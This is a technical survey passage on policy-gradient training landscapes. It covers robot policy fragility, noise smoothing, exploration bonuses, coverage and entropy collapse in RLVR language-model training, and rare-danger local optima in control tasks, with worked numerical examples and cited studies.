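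Rahn and colleagues took 600 policies for a simulated four-legged robot from runs of PPO and two other algorithms. They applied 1,000 alternative updates to each policy, starting from the original policy each time, and recorded the return after each update. Policies with similar average returns differed widely in how much their returns varied. For some policies, up to roughly 10% of single updates cut the return to less than half its most common value. In a two-legged robot, a policy that failed after an update usually walked just like a successful one until it made a sudden misstep and fell.

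Rahn and colleagues also interpolated between policies with similar returns. They found large regions of low return between policies from different runs, but typically not between policies from the same run. They used the lack of such regions within a run to move from a fragile policy to a more stable one with a comparable return.

Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, confirmed the spread, but their results cast doubt on how generally the remedies work. They trained PPO on four simulated robots and compared it with two modified versions. The first, based on the work of Rahn and colleagues, rejects updates that make very low returns more common. The second penalises states whose predicted returns have heavy tails, meaning frequent extreme values. The table gives the standard deviation of the return after a single update, averaged over 10 runs.

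| Robot | PPO | Rejecting risky updates | Penalising heavy tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 196 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 |

Both remedies narrowed the spread on three robots but widened it on the fourth, HalfCheetah. Jabs and colleagues suggest that PPO is already stable on HalfCheetah because its estimate of V tracks changes in return better there. With only four tasks tested, this is more a hypothesis than an established rule.

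### What a slice cannot show

A valley on the straight line between two policies does not prove that they are separate local optima. Ahmed and colleagues illustrate this with the function −(1 − xy)², which reaches its maximum of 0 wherever xy = 1. The points (−0.5, −2) and (−2, −0.5) are both maxima. Halfway between them the function falls to about −0.32, but the curve xy = 1 also connects them, and the function stays at 0 along it. In a neural network, there can also be a valley between two copies of the same policy, because swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the parameters but not the network's behaviour.

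Random steps miss rare improvements when there are many parameters. Suppose an objective with 10,000 parameters equals minus the sum of their squared errors. All the parameters are at 0, which is the best value for every one except the last, whose best value is 2. Moving the last parameter 0.2 towards 2 raises the objective by 0.76. A random step of the same length typically moves that parameter by only 0.002, and the loss from moving the others outweighs the gain. Fewer than one in a million pairs of opposite random steps would show any improvement, so the point looks like a local optimum although its gradient is not zero. Ahmed and colleagues tested a similar function with 10,000 parameters and found that when few directions led upwards, both random steps and noisy gradients missed them unless the noise was small.

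A slice also covers only the area around the policy at its centre. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) centres its slices on the optimum each algorithm found. For policies trained on four simulated robots, those optima look almost spherical. When an algorithm optimises a fixed sequence of motor commands, the slices show many more peaks, particularly for long sequences. This suggests that learning a policy is the easier problem, but a round peak in a slice does not show whether there are higher peaks elsewhere.

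For the same reasons, it is usually impossible to tell from slices whether a stalled run is at a local optimum or on a plateau, because the changes in the objective that distinguish the two can be far smaller than the sampling error. In the earlier task that required 20 correct choices in a row, a slice with a million episodes per point would almost certainly be exactly flat, even though better policies are reachable from every point on it.

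Stronger conclusions need a problem with enough known structure to analyse. *RLVR landscapes for iterated multiplications can be benign* (2026) certifies trapped configurations in one such problem and relates them to the coordination failures and the myopic optima of restricted policies described earlier. Nobody has a comparable certificate for a typical neural-network controller.

### How random actions smooth the objective

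Suppose a robot's policy chooses a single steering angle a from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and training adjusts μ. The objective at μ is the reward averaged over angles near μ, so the reward at exactly μ has little influence if σ is large.

In a constructed example, the reward has two Gaussian-shaped peaks. The first has a height of 10 and a width (standard deviation) of 0.1, and the second has a height of 6 and a width of 1. Averaging a Gaussian peak of height h and width w over Gaussian noise gives another Gaussian peak, with

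height h × w/√(w² + σ²) and width √(w² + σ²).

| Policy noise σ | Height of narrow peak | Height of broad peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 8.9 | 6.0 |
| 0.135 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 5.4 |

With noise above about 0.135, the broad peak becomes better than the narrow one, which may disappear. If the broad peak is at angle 0 and the narrow one at angle 2, noise of 0.5 merges them into a curve with a single maximum near 0. Gradient ascent then moves to the broad peak from every starting angle.

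Whether the noise helps depends on which peak is higher without it. Here the narrow peak has a height of 10, so the noise removes the global optimum. If its height were 5, the noise would remove a bad local optimum instead. The better peak also depends on how accurately the robot will steer in operation. A robot that steers precisely loses 4 points by using the broad peak, but if its steering is inaccurate by about 0.5, the broad peak is the right choice.

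Longer tasks are more complicated because the policy draws new noise at every step and each action changes the later states. Experiments by Ahmed and colleagues suggest that noise still smooths the objective in some of these tasks. They took a poor policy for a one-legged hopping robot and varied only the noise used to evaluate it. Without noise, the return curved downwards in about 85% of random directions. With a noise level of 1, almost all curvature was too small to detect, and the return rose steadily along a straight line to a better policy. The same was true of some, but not all, other pairs of policies for this robot and a two-legged walker. On HalfCheetah, more noise barely changed the objective.

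An algorithm can also add noise to the parameters instead of the actions. *Evolution strategies* evaluate many randomly perturbed copies of a network and move its parameters towards the copies that score well. This update estimates the gradient of the return averaged over the perturbations. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) measured how far they could perturb a trained network before half of the perturbed copies stopped solving the task. Evolution strategies found policies that tolerated larger perturbations than those found by PPO and the other methods tested. The experiments used sequences of changing tasks, in which PPO tends to lose its ability to learn, so the averaging may not explain the whole difference.

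Averaging over parameters can also fail on a plateau. When Nisioti and colleagues reversed the meaning of the actions in two classic control tasks, evolution strategies learned only one of the two versions of each task. When the actions were switched, almost all the perturbed copies of the policy earned the same return, so comparing them gave no direction for the update.

### When an exploration bonus helps

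A designer can fix the noise level or reward the policy for staying random. For a Gaussian policy, entropy equals log σ plus a constant, so an entropy bonus of weight τ adds τ log σ to the objective. Near the broad peak in the example, more noise lowers the expected reward but increases the bonus. These effects balance at σ = 0.5 when τ is about 1.07, and at σ = 0.05 when τ is about 0.015.

Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2024), in *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients*, propose four criteria for when such a bonus helps. Two concern the objective that includes the bonus:

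- *Coherence*: the policy that maximises this objective has a true return within ε of the best possible.
- *Pseudoconcavity*: this objective has a single maximum and no other stationary point.

If both hold, gradient ascent can reach a policy within ε of the best. Bolland and colleagues' main example is a car that starts on the higher of two valley floors. The reward is larger on the lower floor, beyond a hill. The policy has two parameters, which set how strongly it steers towards the lower floor and how noisy it is. They tested separate bonuses for random actions and for visiting varied positions. The table gives the true return at each maximum of the combined objective.

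| Bonus | Weight | True return at the global maximum | True return at the other local maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.8 | 62.2 |
| Varied positions | 0.05 | 71.8 | 62.1 |
| Varied positions | 0.1 | 71.7 | no such maximum |
| Varied positions | 1 | 68.6 | no such maximum |
| Random actions | 0.01 | 71.4 | 61.9 |
| Random actions | 0.1 | 69.1 | 58.6 |
| Random actions | 0.5 | 64.1 | no such maximum |

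With ε = 1, only the bonus for varied positions with a weight of 0.1 meets both criteria. The bonus for random actions removes the local maximum only at a weight that lowers the return by more than 7 points.

A 1999 theorem by Ng and colleagues implies that any bonus preserving the best policy in every decision problem must leave the ranking of all policies unchanged. Such a bonus also leaves every bad local optimum of the return in place. Any bonus that removes these optima must change the ranking, so it will favour the wrong policy in some problems.

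The other two criteria concern gradient estimates from sampled episodes. A bonus is *efficient* if an estimated update has a high probability of improving the combined objective. It is *attractive* if an update also has a high probability of improving the true return throughout a region that contains both the maximum of the combined objective and the maximum of the bonus alone. If the bonus is not attractive, training may reach a policy that maximises the bonus, which is easy to earn, and stay at that policy.

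Bolland and colleagues demonstrate this in a corridor of 15 tiles with a reward only at the far end. The policy has one parameter, the probability of choosing to move right. The policy's return already has a single maximum, so a bonus cannot improve the shape of the objective. But when the probability of moving right is small, a batch of eight episodes almost never contains a reward, so the estimated gradient is almost always zero. Either bonus supplies a gradient towards policies that find the reward.

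The criteria are more useful for explaining these results than for predicting new ones. Checking coherence requires knowing the best policy, which training is supposed to find. The bonus for varied positions requires an estimate of how often the policy visits each position, and the estimation method used for the car would not scale to large problems.

### The price of smoothing

*Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024) analyses policy noise using the heat equation, which describes how temperature differences even out over time. For one state and a fixed Q-function, the average of Q over Gaussian action noise obeys this equation. The unsmoothed Q-function corresponds to the initial temperatures, and the variance σ² to time.

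Heat flow removes fine detail first. A ripple sin(ka) in the Q-function shrinks by a factor of exp(−k²σ²/2). With σ = 0.5, a ripple with k = 1 keeps 88% of its height, while one with k = 10 keeps less than 0.0004%. This smoothing can make gradient ascent possible in *chaotic* systems, where tiny changes in action lead to very different outcomes and the unsmoothed objective may have no gradient.

Running the equation backwards amplifies the detail. As σ falls from 0.5 to zero, the fast ripple grows by a factor of about 270,000, so an error of 0.00001 in the smoothed function becomes 2.7 in the original. Wang and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small change to any smoothed function can make the backward problem unsolvable. They conclude that policy gradient methods are inherently ill-posed when the noise decreases.

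The theorem shows that knowing the objective at one noise level, even very accurately, does not reliably determine its shape at a lower one. However, a training algorithm does not reconstruct the unsmoothed objective from the smoothed one, because it collects new episodes at every noise level.

Wang and colleagues also derive a trade-off from the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis. To remove more fine detail, noise must spread further from the intended action. Gaussian noise already reaches the theoretical limit, so a different shape of noise would not avoid the trade-off.

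In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a hopping robot learned to stand with noise levels of 0.05 and 0.5 but not with 0.005 or 5. A simulated drone with two propellers was harder because it stays level only if the two forces are almost equal, so the optimal policy sits on a very narrow spike in the return. When they started training at the optimal policy, the return fell after one round and never recovered. This fits the theory that noise smooths the spike away, although an update that was too large could also have pushed the policy off the spike.

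### Why reducing the noise gradually gives no guarantee

One compromise is to start training with a lot of noise, to avoid minor local optima, and then reduce the noise so that the final policy is precise. This sometimes works very well. Ahmed and colleagues trained softmax policies with exact gradients on a 5 × 5 grid that had a good reward in one corner and a worse one in another. About 25% of random starting policies ended at a suboptimal policy without an entropy bonus, but none did with a bonus that shrank during training.

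The two-peak example shows how the same approach can fail. With noise of 0.5, training settles near angle 0. Reducing the noise to 0.05 brings back the narrow peak at angle 2, now with a height of 8.9, but the policy is already at a local optimum with a height of 6.0. The better angle is about 40 standard deviations from the policy's mean, so the policy has almost no chance of sampling it. Reducing the noise more slowly makes no difference, because the maximum near 0 exists at every noise level and the policy follows it.

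If the narrow peak had a height of 5, the same schedule would lead from a bad local optimum to the best policy. The outcome depends on how the peaks rank while the noise is high. When the noise width σ is much larger than a peak's width w, the noise reduces the peak's height from h to about h × w/σ. A tall, narrow peak therefore ends up about as high as a low, wide one with the same product of height and width. As the noise decreases, a different peak can become the highest.

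Training often reduces the noise even without a schedule for lowering it. Wang and colleagues prove that, for one state with a fixed Q-function, if training can adjust both the mean and the noise, no policy with noise above zero is a strict local maximum. At the broad peak, reducing the noise from 0.5 to zero raises the average reward from 5.4 to 6. An entropy bonus counteracts this loss of noise, and researchers are actively studying similar ways to preserve randomness in language-model training.

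Bolland and colleagues suggest changing the weight of a bonus during training, but they leave the question of when this guarantees fast convergence to future work. A designer can measure the return once the noise is low, but a high return does not rule out a better optimum that the earlier noise had hidden.

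## Policy gradients in language-model training

Developers use policy gradients to improve a *base model*, a language model that has already learned to predict text from many documents. The robot vacuum cleaner that needed 20 correct choices in a row started from scratch and would almost never earn a reward, whereas a base model may already solve a hard maths problem once in ten attempts. Training can therefore reinforce good answers from the first update, but it can also make those answers rarer.

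The policy here gives the probability of each response to a prompt, where a response is a string of *tokens* (words or parts of words). Much recent training uses *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks each response and rewards the correct ones. For example, the program may compare the response's final answer with the known solution.

### Response coverage

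*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures the quality of a base model by its *response coverage*. This is the average number of samples the model needs to produce a best-scoring response, averaged over all prompts, so lower is better. For a single prompt, the number is 1 divided by the probability of a best-scoring response. If a model gives a best-scoring response half the time on one prompt and 1% of the time on another, its coverage over the two prompts is (2 + 100)/2 = 51.

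Coverage also determines how much a developer can achieve without further training. *Best-of-N sampling* draws N responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. The chance that none of them is a best response is at most the coverage divided by N, so if the coverage is 6, drawing 600 samples per prompt keeps that chance to at most 1%.

Ideally, a policy gradient method would exploit the base model about as efficiently as Best-of-N does. But it samples from the model it is training, whereas Best-of-N always samples from the base model. If an update makes the best response rarer, later batches contain less information about that response.

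### An update that makes the best answer rarer

This can happen even with an exact gradient. In a constructed example, a model gives three answers to a prompt, and its expected reward is 0.64. The table shows the effect of one softmax gradient update with a step size of 1.

| Answer | Reward | Probability before | Gradient | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 10.0% | +0.036 | 9.8% |
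| Second-best | 0.9 | 60.0% | +0.156 | 66.6% |
| Bad | 0 | 30.0% | −0.192 | 23.5% |

Expected reward rises from 0.64 to 0.70, but the best answer becomes less likely. Its parameter increases, but as in the example from Mei and Osband, the second-best answer's parameter increases more than four times as fast, and softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between parameters. The best answer would lose probability at any step size.

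If training continues, the best answer's probability falls to between 5% and 6% over about 60 updates, while expected reward climbs to 0.89. By then the policy almost never gives the bad answer, and the second-best answer is no longer better than average, so the best answer's probability starts to rise again. Unlike the premature commitment described earlier, this temporary drop does not depend on unlucky samples.

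### The coverage-collapse theorem

Huang and colleagues prove that the loss can be exponentially large. For any target gap ε up to 1/64, they construct a problem with one prompt. The best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1/6 in the base model, so the coverage is 6. The second-best response has a reward of 1 − 3ε and a probability of 1/3. The remaining half of the probability is split among about 1/ε responses with zero reward.

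The collapse is much deeper than in the three-answer example because there are so many worthless responses. In that example, the bad answer's parameter fell quickly, which soon ended the second-best answer's advantage. Here each worthless response is so rare that its parameter hardly changes. Nearly all the change is in the second-best response's parameter, and its rise reduces the probabilities of the best response and the worthless ones by almost the same factor. The average reward therefore stays just below the second-best reward for a very long time, and the second-best response keeps gaining probability.

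The theorem covers exact gradients and any fixed step size α up to 1/5. It also allows a penalty of any fixed strength for moving away from the base model. If the model eventually gets within ε of the best possible reward and stays there, it must first pass through a policy whose coverage is above e^(1/(4√ε))/7. The number of updates is at least

e^(1/(4√ε)) / (630 α√ε).

Expected reward rises throughout the collapse, so the reward curve gives no warning. With α = 1/5, the bounds are as follows.

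| Target gap ε | Coverage at its worst | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | no useful bound | at least 1 |
| 0.001 | above 387 | at least 680 |
| 0.0001 | above 10 billion | at least 57 billion |

Without any penalty, the bound on updates is far larger still, about 10²⁵ for ε = 0.001.

The delay is enormous only when the target is extremely precise, and the stalled model mostly gives the second-best response, which earns a reward of 0.9997 when ε = 0.0001. The theorem therefore shows that a model can almost entirely stop giving a response it used to give one time in six, but it does not show a large loss of reward.

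Huang and colleagues also simulated a version with a larger difference in reward. The best response earned 1 and had a probability of 1/16, the second-best earned 0.8, and 100 others earned nothing. Training with a weak penalty plateaued for a long time and first reached a reward of 0.99 after 7,364 updates.

### Why a penalty for leaving the base model fails

The usual penalty is a weight β times the *KL divergence* from the base model. This is the average of log(π(y)/π_base(y)) over the responses y that the current model gives, where π and π_base are the probabilities of y under the current model and the base model. The policy that maximises reward minus this penalty has probabilities proportional to

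π_base(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

In the three-answer example, the probability of the best answer can reach only 13% when β = 1, because the penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. For it to reach 90%, the designer has to reduce β to about 0.025.

Such a weak penalty does little to stop the best answer from becoming rare during training. The penalty averages over the current model's responses, so a rare answer contributes almost nothing to it. It does raise the effective reward of an answer that has become rarer than it was in the base model, but only by β times the logarithm of the factor by which the answer's probability fell. With β = 0.025, a tenfold fall adds less than 0.06, and the gradient multiplies this addition by the answer's probability, which is now tiny.

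The proof shows that, in the constructed problem, the model can stay within ε of the best reward only if the penalty weight β is at most about 2.2ε, and any penalty that weak allows the collapse.

### How resetting the reference model helps

The alternative is to use a strong penalty but measure it from a recent copy of the model instead of the original base model. In each round of training, the model improves a little while staying close to this *reference model*, and the improved model then becomes the reference for the next round.

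If the algorithm solved each round exactly, it would multiply the probability of every answer by exp(r/β) and rescale, as the natural policy gradient does in one-step problems. In the three-answer example with β = 1, the best answer rises from 10% to 13% in the first round, overtakes the second-best after 18 rounds and reaches 90% after 40. A single round with β = 0.025 has the same solution as those 40 rounds, but ordinary gradient ascent makes the best answer rarer before reaching that solution. With resets, each round's solution makes the best answer more common.

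In the simulation by Huang and colleagues, resets allowed a penalty about 30 times as strong and still shortened training:

| Reference model | Penalty weight β | Updates to reach a reward of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the base model | 0.042 | 7,364 |
| Reset every 100 updates | 1.28 | 2,911 |
| Reset every 10 updates | 1.28 | 520 |

Real algorithms solve each round only approximately, and the errors accumulate. Huang and colleagues prove that the method still works if the error in each round is small enough, though the allowed error shrinks roughly with the inverse square of the number of rounds. On most prompts, the model then always gives best responses at least half as often as the base model did. For 100 rounds, this guarantee covers at least 79% of prompts, so it allows serious losses on the rest.

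For a simplified version of PPO with resets and no clipping, the number of updates grows roughly in proportion to the base model's coverage and to 1/ε³. This result relies on strong assumptions:

- The theory treats a whole response as one action, so it does not cover agents that act, observe the result and act again.
- Training adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of features, whereas real training usually changes the features as well.
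- The reward must be a linear function of the same features.

Several well-known training procedures already resemble this method. Huang and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-R1 used periodic resets, and that the Kimi K1.5 and K2 models used the current model as the reference. Other successful systems use no KL penalty. Many also take only one to four gradient steps per round, although in theory each round should be solved fairly accurately. The success of these systems is weak evidence about resets because they differ in many other ways.

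### What changes with right-or-wrong rewards

The theorem depends on a second-best response that earns almost as much as the best one. No such response exists when a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. On a single prompt, the expected reward then equals the probability of a correct answer, so any update that raises the expected reward also improves coverage. The theorem's mechanism applies more naturally to graded rewards, such as scores for writing quality.

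Coverage can still get worse when the model trains on many prompts, because they share the network's parameters. An update that helps on one problem may hurt on another. In a constructed example, training improves an easy problem A at the expense of a harder problem B:

| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | Average with one attempt | Average with 100 attempts | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
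| Before training | 50% | 5% | 27.5% | 99.7% | 11 |
| After training | 95% | 1% | 48% | 82% | 51 |

After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model performs much better than before when given one attempt, but clearly worse when given a hundred. This pattern is central to the dispute over what RLVR teaches, and researchers often link it to a loss of randomness during training.

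### Entropy collapse in large models

Researchers track this loss using the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, and call a rapid fall towards zero *entropy collapse*. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured entropy while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on a standard set of maths problems. Each batch contained eight responses to each of 32 problems. Under GRPO, entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply within the first 50 steps and soon came close to zero.

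Even the starting value is low. A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 93% and 7% has an entropy of about 0.25.

One explanation focuses on which tokens the updates reinforce. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, derive an approximate formula for the change in entropy after each update. Its sign depends on whether the response was correct and whether the token was common or rare:

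| | Correct response | Incorrect response |
|---|---|---|
| Common token | entropy falls | entropy rises |
| Rare token | entropy rises | entropy falls |

A token counts as common if its probability is above about e^(−H), where H is the entropy at that point in the response, and as rare if it is below. For H = 0.25, the threshold is 78%. Since the model samples common tokens far more often than rare ones, rewarding correct responses mostly strengthens tokens that are already likely. An experiment by Hao and colleagues supports this. Entropy collapsed rapidly when they trained only on correct responses and stayed high when they trained only on incorrect ones.

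Another explanation is clipping, PPO's rule for discouraging large changes in probability, which GRPO also uses. With the usual limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 1% to only 1.2%, while a token at 90% can reach 100%. The rule therefore restricts rare tokens more than common ones. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, call clipping a primary influence on entropy. They loosened the upper limit for rare tokens and tightened it for common ones, and entropy rose steadily during training.

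Clipping cannot be the whole cause, however. Xu and colleagues also trained a version with only one update per batch, where clipping has no effect because the model being updated is still the one that produced the responses. Entropy collapsed in almost the same way. Clipping can speed up or slow down the collapse, but the basic imbalance is present without it.

The formulas are still rough. Hao and colleagues compared their predictions with the actual changes in entropy in three models and found correlations of 0.39 to 0.42, compared with about zero to 0.05 for an earlier formula by Cui and colleagues. This is a large improvement, but a correlation of 0.4 still leaves most of the variation unexplained. The derivation also assumes that every token has its own independent parameter in every context, which is not true of a neural network.

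### Whether lost entropy stops learning

Low entropy is a concern only if the model is still making mistakes, since a model that always gives the right answer has no entropy either. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that, without entropy control, the length of the policy gradient is at most twice the policy's entropy. A model with almost no entropy is therefore on a plateau, however good or bad its answers are.

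GRPO can also stall because it compares responses only within a group. If every response in a group is correct, or every response is wrong, the group contributes nothing to the gradient. With eight responses per problem, this happens in less than 1% of groups if the model solves the problem half the time, but in 66% if its success rate is 5% or 95%, and in 92% if it is 1% or 99%. A model that nearly always makes the same mistake therefore gets almost no signal to correct it.

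Cui and colleagues reported a regularity in 2025 that suggests a ceiling on performance. According to Chen and colleagues, performance R and entropy H follow

R = −a · exp(H) + b,

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. As entropy falls to zero, performance approaches b − a and can go no higher. But this is a fitted curve, and it does not show that keeping entropy high would raise the ceiling.

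Interventions on entropy provide more direct evidence. Xu and colleagues estimate how much each token's update will raise or lower entropy, then rescale the updates so that the two effects balance. If the decreases total 3 units and the increases total 1, the method halves the decreases and multiplies the increases by 1.5, so each totals 1.5. They report more stable training and better results on six mathematical benchmarks. Hao and colleagues reduce the weight of tokens that would change entropy too much, and report gains in mathematics and coding for models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

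Another approach is to make the model continue text it did not write. In *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 7,500 maths problems. In 20% of cases, the model had to continue a partial solution written by a much smaller model. These unfamiliar openings kept entropy higher early in training and lowered the average training reward. Entropy later fell to about the same level as under ordinary GRPO, yet the models performed better than with GRPO, especially when they had many attempts at each problem. This suggests that what the model explores early in training may matter more than its final entropy.

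These experiments don't show that entropy caused the better results, because each method also changes which responses the model learns from. Hao and colleagues tested two methods that give larger advantages to high-entropy tokens and found that they sped up entropy collapse once entropy had started to fall. Xu and colleagues warn that an ordinary entropy bonus can instead raise entropy too much late in training and overwhelm the reward signal.

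### Does training add abilities?

The dispute over new abilities centers on *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If RLVR only makes existing solutions more frequent, the base model should solve as many problems as the trained model when both have enough attempts. Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that it does. As Shen and colleagues describe the result, the base model can overtake the trained model at large k.

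*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sorts problems by the base model's performance to find where the losses occur. It attributes the reversal to "boundary" problems, which the base model rarely solves in one attempt but can solve in many. On these problems, training commits the model to one approach before it has found a reliable one. Problems that the base model cannot solve at all contribute little, because the base model has almost no coverage of them to lose. The paper's remedy aims only to preserve solutions that the base model already had.

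Other findings support the view that training mostly amplifies what the base model can already do. Earlier studies cited in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found that base models already backtrack and check their own work, behaviours that people often credit to reinforcement learning. Theory also gives a reason to expect amplification, because training gets no direct signal from a correct solution that the model never samples.

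On the other side, Huang and colleagues cite two 2025 papers. *ProRL*, by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, argues that prolonged training expands the range of problems a model can solve. Lifan Yuan and colleagues argue that models learn new skills by combining old ones. On this second view, a model can get around the lack of signal on a hard problem by learning its parts from easier ones.

Suppose a problem requires ten skills, and the base model applies each one correctly 30% of the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem about once in 170,000 attempts, so training on that problem alone would almost never produce a reward. If training on easier problems raises each skill to 90%, the model solves the hard problem 35% of the time. The base model already had each skill, but in a test with 1,000 attempts it would almost certainly have failed every time and been judged unable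 to solve the hard problem. Huang and colleagues cite a 2026 theoretical analysis that supports this approach, in which a mixture of easy and hard tasks lets training progress from the easy tasks to the hard ones.

The example also shows that the disagreement is partly about definitions. A softmax policy gives every response some probability, so strictly speaking, no response is ever new. In practice, a response with a probability of one in a trillion is effectively never sampled, so whether a solution counts as new depends on how many attempts the test allows.

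A correct final answer at large k does not prove that the base model could reason its way to the solution, because it may have guessed. Answers on the AIME, a mathematics competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that guessed uniformly at random would have about a 12% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 128 attempts, and about a 63% chance in 1,000 attempts.

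*What RL Brings to Reasoning*, from October 2026, tests several explanations for the gain from RL more directly than a comparison of pass@k curves can. It does this by intervening on the base model behind one RL-trained model, using hard competition problems. Its subtitle describes the gain as "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make". This falls between the two camps, since a few changed choices could account for the gain even if the base model can already carry out the other steps. But the experiment covers only one trained model, and the answer may differ for longer training or for tasks that combine skills in new ways.

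## Unsafe local optima in control tasks

A language model that converges to second-best answers loses some of its score, while a robot or car may lose return partly through collisions. Return adds all rewards and penalties into one number, so a policy can cause many accidents even when its return is only modestly below the optimum.

### A short route with a 1% crash risk

In a hypothetical example, a delivery robot can take a short route or a detour. The short route earns 10 points, but one trip in a hundred ends in a crash with a 500-point penalty, so the expected return is 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 5. The detour earns 8 points and has no crashes. It requires two turns, and a robot that makes only one reaches a dead end and earns 0.

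If p and q are the probabilities of making the first and second turns, the expected return is

J = 5(1 − p)(1 − q) + 8pq.

This has the same form as the earlier junction example, so always taking the short route is a local optimum. With small steps, gradient ascent converges to that policy whenever p + q starts below 10/13, which is true of about 30% of possible starts. For example, a robot that begins with a 30% chance of making each turn learns the short route.

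Over 100,000 trips, that robot would crash about 1,000 times, yet its optimality gap is only 3 points per trip. No one could infer the crashes from its return alone, because a robot that drove the detour slowly enough to earn 5 would have the same return without crashing.

The size of the crash penalty determines whether the trap exists:

| Cost of a crash | Expected return of the short route | Best policy | Starts that end at the short route |
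|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | short route | 56% |
| 500 | 5 | detour | 30% |
| 900 | 1 | detour | 2% |
| 2,000 | −10 | detour | none |

With a crash penalty of 100, the short route is the global optimum, so better training would not prevent the crashes. Between 200 and 1,000, the detour is better, but the short route is still a local optimum. Above 1,000, the short route earns less than the dead end, and exact gradients lead to the detour from every starting point.

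Gradients estimated from sampled trips are less reliable. A batch of 50 trips on the short route has a 61% chance of containing no crash. The average return in a batch without a crash is 10, however large the crash penalty is.

### Why rare dangers have little influence on training

The policy gradient weights each state by its occupancy. Suppose a person steps in front of a robot at one decision in 10,000, and driving on then loses 500 points more than braking. If the robot brakes half the time, the slope for braking in that state is proportional to

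1/10,000 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 500 = 0.0125.

A routine choice that comes up in half of all decisions and makes a difference of only 1 point has a slope of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 = 0.125. This slope is ten times as large, even though the stakes are 500 times smaller.

This weighting is correct for maximising return, but it makes the emergency response slow to learn. In a neural network, the routine choice can also override that response because the two share parameters. A batch of 2,048 decisions also has less than a one in five chance of containing the emergency. As the robot learns to keep away from people, emergencies become even rarer, and it gets less practice at handling them.

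Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, analyse the noise this causes. They divide driving data into ordinary samples, whose contributions to the gradient cancel out on average, and critical samples, which contain all the useful information. Replacing the ordinary contributions with zero leaves the expected gradient unchanged and reduces the variance of the estimate by a factor of at least 1/ρ, where ρ is the share of samples that are critical. If one sample in a million is critical, the variance falls by a factor of at least a million.

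The theorem assumes that critical samples have gradients of about the same size as ordinary ones, which Liu and Feng consider plausible early in training. It is difficult to apply because nobody knows in advance which samples are critical. The algorithm needs near misses as well as crashes to learn which actions prevent a crash. Discarding ordinary samples also doesn't create more critical ones. If one sample in a million is critical, a batch of 10,000 still has only a 1% chance of containing any.

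In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained simulated cars with PPO and noticed that orderly driving produced advantages near zero, and so almost no gradient. Their system, Gigaflow, discards the samples with the smallest estimated advantages, up to 80% of the total.

Another approach is to make dangerous states more common in training. *SEA-Nav* (2026), which trains a four-legged robot to move through clutter, restarts some episodes about two seconds before a collision so that the robot can try again. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) lets a robot collide several times before an episode ends. When episodes end at the first collision, as they usually do, the robot gets little practice with difficult arrangements of obstacles. In simulation, allowing a few collisions sped up early learning. Both methods change which states training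 covers, much as a better choice of starting states does in the theory.

### Obstacle avoidance with PPO

*Deep RL for Autonomous Robots* (Andersson and Doherty, 2019) showed that PPO could have trouble learning safe behaviour even in a very simple task. A simulated robot had to stay near the centre of a 3-metre square while avoiding up to three moving obstacles, each a metre wide. It controlled its velocity directly and could move twice as fast as the obstacles. Its reward fell as it moved away from the centre, and each collision subtracted up to 500 points, depending on how far the robot overlapped the obstacle. Andersson and Doherty chose this penalty so that moving away from the centre would always be better than a significant collision.

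With fixed obstacles, PPO learned the task within 500,000 steps. Moving obstacles required at least ten times as much experience. The reward curve seemed to level off after about 5 million steps, but on a logarithmic scale some runs were still improving at 40 million steps (about 46 days of simulated time), while others appeared stuck. The robots still had a hard collision (more than 20% overlap) every five to ten minutes. Training for up to 120 million steps with more cautious settings helped only a little.

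The policy class probably contained a safe policy, because neural networks trained by imitation had already handled harder versions of the task safely. Andersson and Doherty therefore used two simpler experiments to look for causes in the training process.

In one control task, a robot moved along a line towards a goal covered by an obstacle. The best policy is deterministic, since a random movement can cause a collision. However, when the robot's movements were unpredictable, training with little policy noise was much slower than training with a lot. This suggests that progress slows as the policy approaches the precision it needs.

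In the other experiment, the robot started close to a known bad local optimum among static obstacles. Four of five runs ended there, even with high policy noise. With so few runs, a 95% confidence interval for the true share extends from about 28% to 99%. Because the starting point was chosen deliberately, the result shows how difficult it is for a policy to leave the local optimum, but not how often ordinary training reaches it.

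The experiments do not fully separate slow convergence from local optima as causes of the original collisions. Andersson and Doherty suspected that some runs were stuck mainly because of noise in the policy, and they did not rule out that a thorough search over PPO's settings would solve the problem.

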